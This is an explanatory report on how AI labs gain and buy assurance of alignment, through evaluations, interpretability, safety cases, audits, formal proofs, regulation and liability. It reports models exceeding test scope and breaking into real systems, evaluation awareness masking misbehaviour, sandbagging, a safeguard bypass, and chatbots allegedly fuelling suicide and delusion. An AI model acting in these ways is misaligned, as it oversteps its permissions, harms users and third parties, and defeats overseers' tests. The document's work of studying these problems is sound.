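An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims and respects the limits its developers intend. AI labs already pay for evidence of alignment, though none of it is as conclusive as Intel's proof that a multiplier is correct. They test how a model behaves, study its internal workings, write arguments that the risk is acceptable, and let outsiders check some of this work. Some researchers hope to add mathematical guarantees.

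### Testing what a model does

In a behavioural evaluation, testers give a model a task and record what it does. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as writing code that breaks into computers, and others test for misconduct. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

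Misconduct this frequent is easy to find, but ruling out rare misconduct takes many tests. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So a lab that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times daily.

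The formula also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in real use. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

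Tests of ability can fail in a different way, by being too easy. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what it could do, but the model did too well for the tests to set one. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

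Labs run many evaluations themselves and commission others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions METR's tests for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research's tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular's tests of hacking skill.

Checking a model's alignment takes experts' time and computing power, and looking for rare events takes a lot of both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that began after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a fourth in transcripts that the search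 had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If each review used ten cents' worth of computing, Claude's reviews alone would have cost $920,000.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes as it works, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas. To find out whether a model recognises tests, they might proceed like this:

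1. They record the model's internal activity on prompts that are obviously tests and on prompts from ordinary use.
2. They look for a pattern that appears in the first group and not in the second.
3. They check whether the same pattern appears during the lab's alignment tests.
4. They suppress the pattern and run the tests again. If the model now behaves worse, its good results depended partly on recognising the test.

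This can expose a problem that behavioural tests alone would miss. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no problem exists, because researchers can only find patterns they know how to look for.

The work also requires access to a model's internals, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use this access to check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But they include this check only in audits that go deeper than was usual when they wrote, in January 2026.

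### Arguing that the risk is low

A lab also has to combine its evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic does this in reports that resemble safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with a review by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment includes these claims:

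- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

If "very unlikely" means a 3% chance and "somewhat likely" means 60%, safeguards would cut the risk from 3% to 1.2%. This reduction is useful, but most of the reassurance has to come from the other claims.

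Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

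The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops working as models improve, and METR's hardest tasks had already failed to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic has also become less confident, rating the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

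A good record in use is some evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. In its March review, METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The fourth break-in that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model. It happened in January, in a test rather than in public use, but nobody knew about it for about seven months.

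### Four levels of audit

Outsiders' access limits how well they can check a lab's claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors get | What they still take on trust | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
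| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks testing one system from outside, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months with several systems, full safety cases and interviews with staff | That their samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to every model and major decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
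| AAL-4 | The same, plus surprise inspections and tests of the chips themselves | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments then used only public information and products, and the best added a short period of special access to one system. An auditor at this level might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That report could be true and still mislead people about the company, which might be using a more powerful model internally or might loosen a filter the week after the audit.

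AAL-2 deals with some of these problems. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud.

To reach AAL-3, auditors would have to know about every large training run, including any the company wanted to hide. One approach is to track how the company uses all of its computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its records account for 70 million, the other two million could be idle time or a secret training run. The auditors would also need to know that nobody had falsified the records, and the methods for showing this across a whole company weren't ready. Tools for protecting secrets during an audit were also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a system that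 lets each side hide its data from the other, but only on small models that customers did not use.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect its buildings at short notice and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that a future agreement between the United States and China might need it.

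### Audits since January 2026

Outside assessors' access to AI labs has improved quickly. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This level of access goes well beyond AAL-1 and looks closest to AAL-2.

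METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Readers can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement about which is right.

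That makes the evaluator's independence especially important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which is stricter than the rule for accountants. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as managers once chose their auditors, and decides what they may publish.

### The costs beyond the fee

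The fees are small for a company of this size. AAL-3 would cost several million dollars a year, which isn't far above the $2.3m that the average public company once spent on section 404. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), lists $500bn of deals for computing power among the company's recent decisions. A $5m audit fee is one hundred-thousandth of that.

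Delay probably costs more. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major new model appears about every 110 days. A three-week audit before release would take up about a fifth of that time. A four-month audit would finish after the next model was due, so the lab would have to hold back the first model or release it before the auditors reported.

Safety measures can also make a product less useful. A strict filter against biological weapons will turn away some legitimate biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in his reply to Calvin that several of the company's steps, including its biological safeguards, had been very costly commercially. Mowshowitz's summary of the reply also lists a delay to Mythos among those steps. Amodei put no figure on these costs, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

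Gomez and colleagues rank different kinds of audit by cost and by how long the results stay valid. Tests of a model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Reviews of governance, such as who can stop a release, cost the least and stay valid the longest. Yet in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that labs were getting assurance about governance or about whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Labs were mostly buying tests of their models. They had some reason to, since only these tests give direct evidence of how dangerous a model is.

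### Mathematical guarantees

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious kind of assurance, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

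For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would predict the patient's blood sugar from meals and insulin doses. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below 4 millimoles per litre. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's doses satisfy this rule for every meal up to a certain size. Exercise also lowers blood sugar, so if the world model left it out, the proof would be valid but the patient could still be in danger. A general-purpose assistant would need a far larger world model, which would have to predict how people act on the assistant's advice.

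The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a programme to pursue these ideas. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled the selection process for the programme's machine-learning strand and widened its work on tools to cover the verification of software and hardware. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity.

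The change fits what other researchers thought possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It described better prospects for proving properties of the code that AI writes and of the software that surrounds or contains a model.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a theoretical objection, arguing that no fixed system of proof can prove every safe AI system safe, because some AI systems contain more information than its axioms can capture. Faster computers would not remove this limit. But engineers only need to build one useful system that they can prove safe, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

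### Nobody can write the whole specification

Deciding what to prove is the harder problem. The rule for train doors in the Paris metro example involved only things a computer can measure. No one has a comparable rule for good behaviour by a general-purpose model. "Never help anyone break into a computer" would stop a model from helping a company test its own defences. Adding "without permission" helps only if the model can identify who has permission, and a criminal can lie about that. Other rules would need definitions of harm, deception or fair treatment, and people disagree about those definitions.

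A lab could specify part of what it wants and prove that its system meets that specification, but many serious flaws can lie outside what a specification models, as the LOCK operating system showed. Testing is less limited by this problem because testers can recognise bad behaviour without a complete definition of it, but they still have to think of the situations in which it might occur.

Many useful checks don't depend on a definition of good behaviour. For example, The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its filters against biological weapons on about 133 million contractors' chats. An auditor could have found this by comparing where Anthropic used its models with where the filters were on. But such an audit shows only whether a company does what it says, and a lab could follow all its procedures and still release a misaligned model.

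Narrow guarantees can help in a similar way. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests happened because the test environment was connected to the internet. "Nothing in this environment can send data outside it" is a precise specification, and a proof of it would hold whatever the model was trying to do. The proof would have to cover the network settings as well as the software, since the fault was in the settings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of proof for access controls, the isolation of sensitive processes, and limits on where an agent can operate.

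### Will AI make proof cheap?

These narrow proofs are also likely to get much cheaper. Proofs used to require slow work by specialists, but AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that coding agents will make proof practical for many parts of a lab's infrastructure where it used to cost too much. ARIA wants to equip fleets of agents to produce verified software. A lab doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, separate program can check every step.

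Cheaper proofs would not reduce the other costs by as much. On LOCK, writing the specifications took far more effort than the proofs did. AI can help write specifications too, but no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. If an AI writes both the program and the specification, the two could match and both be wrong, as with the sorting program that returned only empty lists. People would still have to read and understand the specification.

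Labs may therefore soon be able to afford proof for the systems that contain their models, even though they have no way to prove that the models are aligned. But containment limits what agents can do, and customers want agents that can browse the web, send email and change files. A proof that an agent stays within approved systems also doesn't show that it will behave well inside them.

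## Law and government pressure on AI labs

AI labs began paying for tests and audits voluntarily, but governments now require some of this work.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | State attorney general | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m |
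| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor the developer hires | $1m, then $3m |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Model tests, risk assessments, security, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None |

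### California and New York

All three state laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500m in the previous year.

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so the law covers alignment as well as misuse. Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

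The developer has to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and manages models that it uses only internally. But the developer decides what to promise. If a lab promises not to release a model that helps more than 5% of novices through a key step in making a weapon, it could easily break that promise and face a fine. It could avoid almost all of that risk by promising only to consider expert advice before each release. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

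California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the law probably adds little to what they spend. Its main benefit is that it bars labs from quietly ignoring their own frameworks and from making misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless those claims were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York replaced its frontier AI law with a much weaker one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 with the version that replaced it in March 2026. The original required a yearly independent audit, banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. The new version dropped the audit and the ban and cut the fines by 90%. California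 made similar changes to SB 53 before passing it. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, describes an earlier version with yearly audits, and a California Assembly analysis records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave the new office power to write further rules. The office could then ask for more detailed reports without another law.

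### The Illinois audit

Illinois restored the audit requirement. From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report.

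The audit covers compliance with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. It could expose a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. The law firm Akerman compares the law to federal securities rules, under which companies must disclose the facts and investors judge for themselves.

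Illinois officials also receive only the redacted report, so they will have trouble telling a careful audit from a superficial one if the developer has removed the evidence that would show the difference.

Few firms are ready to do the work. Latham & Watkins points out that accountants may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that labs could use the four largest accounting firms or research groups such as METR.

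### What the fines amount to

A $1m fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. A lab with annual revenue of $20bn takes in $1m every 26 minutes. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes modest.

Breaking a promise could save a lab far more than the penalty. If a new model would raise that lab's revenue by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $38m. Following a framework that required another month of testing would cost about $150m, compared with $1m for breaking it. Even the Illinois audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit of several systems costs $1m or more, although a check of legal compliance might be cheaper.

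These sums may understate the pressure. The fines apply to each violation, so an attorney general might seek several at once. A safety lawsuit would also attract publicity, which could put off customers and investors. But by the cost rule at the start of this report, a lab would rarely buy expensive assurance just to avoid the fines.

Registration could give the states more leverage. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a lab can register without providing any evidence that its models are safe. Illinois has a similar rule. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text from before the governor signed the bill.

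### The European Union

The EU's penalties are large enough to affect whether AI labs find assurance worth paying for. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. All providers have to document their models. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

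A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess. A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also have independent evaluators test the model. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a company that searches for qualified evaluators but can't find any. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the rule.

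The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for the lab with $20bn of revenue would be $600m, 600 times California's maximum. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

This is the strongest measure in force because it combines specific evidence with a penalty that a large lab would notice. But by December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there is little record of how it uses them. It must also judge whether each lab's limit on acceptable risk is strict enough, without an accepted standard for doing so.

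### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in the two-page document:

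1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, which probably explains the wording about breaking into systems.

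The accord set no deadlines, but after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date too.

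The commitments are still voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the accord has no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Each company also writes the minimum standards itself, and it can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle them.

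Nuclear operators policed themselves too, but a regulator could close their plants and their insurer could refuse to cover them. The accord mentions no such threat. But its signatories had a recent reason to stay on good terms with the government.

### The government stops a sale

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

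*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

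David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

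Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that both models were back by 1 July. Losing half its sales for those 19 days would cost the lab with $20bn of revenue about $520m, though many customers would probably use its older models in the meantime. The order was therefore potentially a far larger penalty than any state fine.

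OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before the full launch in July. But a White House official told CNBC, in a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases.

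### What evidence would have satisfied the government?

The government has not published a standard, so nobody outside it knows what it requires. On 2 June Trump signed an order that created a voluntary system for reviewing new models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order could be the basis for good regulation but should have been compulsory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid the usual rulemaking process. The withdrawal four days after Heath wrote supported that concern. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the withdrawal as the same licensing system that the order had ruled out, with even less process.

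The government completed its detailed framework in August but kept it secret, and by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. When the Commerce Secretary let partners use Mythos 5 again, he found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Other labs can't tell from that phrase what to build or test.

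Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI lab facing an unpublished standard doesn't know what evidence the authority will accept, so it can't plan to produce it. The lab may run more tests, but it may also decide that lobbying or avoiding political disputes would protect it better. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

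The government's defenders can reply that officials sometimes have to act on a threat before a standard for it exists. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The threat of another order could also encourage labs to strengthen their safeguards against misuse. But the dispute was about misuse, so it gave labs little reason to buy evidence about what a model might do on its own.

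The power may not last in its present form. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests members doubted the existing law was enough. The Harvard Law Review also describes the rules as a strained fit. Even so, a lab losing sales every day may settle with the government long before a court decides.

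### Licensing with published rules

Congress could replace this improvised power with a licensing system. A few days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessment showed that its risks were unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. The Constitution may also limit licensing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

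A licence would put far more pressure on labs than the state fines do, because a lab without one would lose all its sales. But it is hard to decide what evidence should earn a licence. If licences depended on the tests available today, labs would keep buying those tests even after researchers found better ones. American aviation's main software standard took 19 years to give full credit for mathematical proof. At the recent pace, AI labs would release about 60 generations of models in that time.

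Legislators could avoid some of this by setting a general goal and letting an agency update the details. The agency would need experts who could challenge the labs' experts, and it would have to pay enough to keep them. Otherwise it would come to depend on the labs for information, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. Regulators could also become too strict. If officials expect more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one, they may hold back models whose benefits outweigh their risks.

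### Inspecting the auditors

Legislators could also leave release decisions to the labs but make audits compulsory and supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors in the United States. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could stop a bad auditor from working. They also want auditors to earn accreditation, with different grades for different kinds of work. Several of the group work for organisations that could sell these audits, but their proposal would make it harder for those organisations to audit badly.

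Such a body could fill gaps in both the Illinois law and the White House accord. It could define independence, set minimum qualifications and read the full reports that Illinois officials won't receive. If two labs' auditors disagreed about the same kind of safeguard, it could find out why.

Auditors might learn to satisfy the inspectors by just completing a checklist, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and pursue unexpected problems. They also want a finding to lapse when something it depended on changes. For example, an auditor might approve a lab's monitoring on the condition that it covers every internal agent. If the lab then exempted some agents, the approval would end at once instead of lasting until the next yearly report.

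This flexibility would make the auditors harder to supervise. The PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing rules. Experts still disagree about how to show that a model is aligned, so inspectors would often struggle to judge whether an auditor's conclusion was right. The new body would also compete with auditors, labs and governments for few experts.

### Small developers

Any of these systems could be too expensive for small companies, which Desai warns would leave gaps in the market. The state laws deal with this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue over $500m, for which a $1m audit is a minor cost.

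But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A new lab could raise $5bn from investors and train an extremely powerful model before selling anything. It would have to report incidents, but none of the three laws would require it to have a full framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A threshold based on a model's abilities or its computing costs would cover the new lab and exempt a large company that sold only harmless models.

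### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and compete for clients. American bills call such bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can change their rules faster.

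AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.
- A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 sets up a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a developer defend itself in court without protecting it completely.

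The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their IVO, as companies do with their auditors. If one IVO required three months of testing and another required three weeks, most labs would prefer the second.

Under Hadfield's system, the government can address this by taking away the licence of an IVO whose clients cause too much harm. That could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because officials could compare the IVOs' records every year. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict IVO keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 3%. If each has five clients, the strict one has a 78% chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one has a 47% chance. Officials who judged IVOs only by their records could easily renew the lax one's licence.

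They would have to look for earlier warnings, perhaps by repeating some of the IVOs' tests without notice, as researchers did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. This would require some of the technical expertise the system was supposed to let the government do without. Spot checks like these would still take fewer experts than checking every model directly, so an IVO system could make sense if the government paid for them.

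Connecticut's pilot should show whether any developers want certificates that the law doesn't require. A certificate that helps only in court has little value to a lab that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit.

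## Liability and insurance for AI labs

American courts have decided very little so far about what AI developers owe the people their models harm. Many insurers have responded to the uncertainty by preparing to stop covering AI.

### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product, such as one with a flawed design or a missing warning, can be liable even if it was careful. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against OpenAI for a woman who says her former boyfriend stalked her, makes both kinds of claim. It also alleges negligent entrustment, the claim people bring against someone who knowingly lends a car to a dangerous driver.

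Negligence and design-defect claims overlap because many courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost. A person hurt by a misaligned model could therefore lose a lawsuit because nobody knows how to build a better-aligned one.

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. The claimant has to show that the developer's failure more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice about a drug raises the number of people with a certain complication from 100 to 140. The advice caused 40 of the 140 cases, so the chance that it caused any given patient's complication is only 29%. Without better evidence, all 140 patients would lose their claims. Chat logs help because they record what the model said, but they can't show what the person would have done without the advice.

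Developers can also argue that a chatbot isn't a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to words and ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two readers of a mushroom guide who had sued its publisher after eating poisonous mushrooms. More recently, Megan Garcia sued over Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about defects in the app but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

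Courts rarely hold a company liable for someone else's crime that it could not have foreseen. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

That defence is weaker when someone has warned the company about a particular user. In the stalking case, OpenAI said it suspended the man's account as soon as it learned of the situation, but the woman's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs.

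### The chatbot cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused his suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar case over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all twelve.

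One case involves a victim who took no part in the conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause his estate's suit. The ruling dealt with the overlap between the two suits, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

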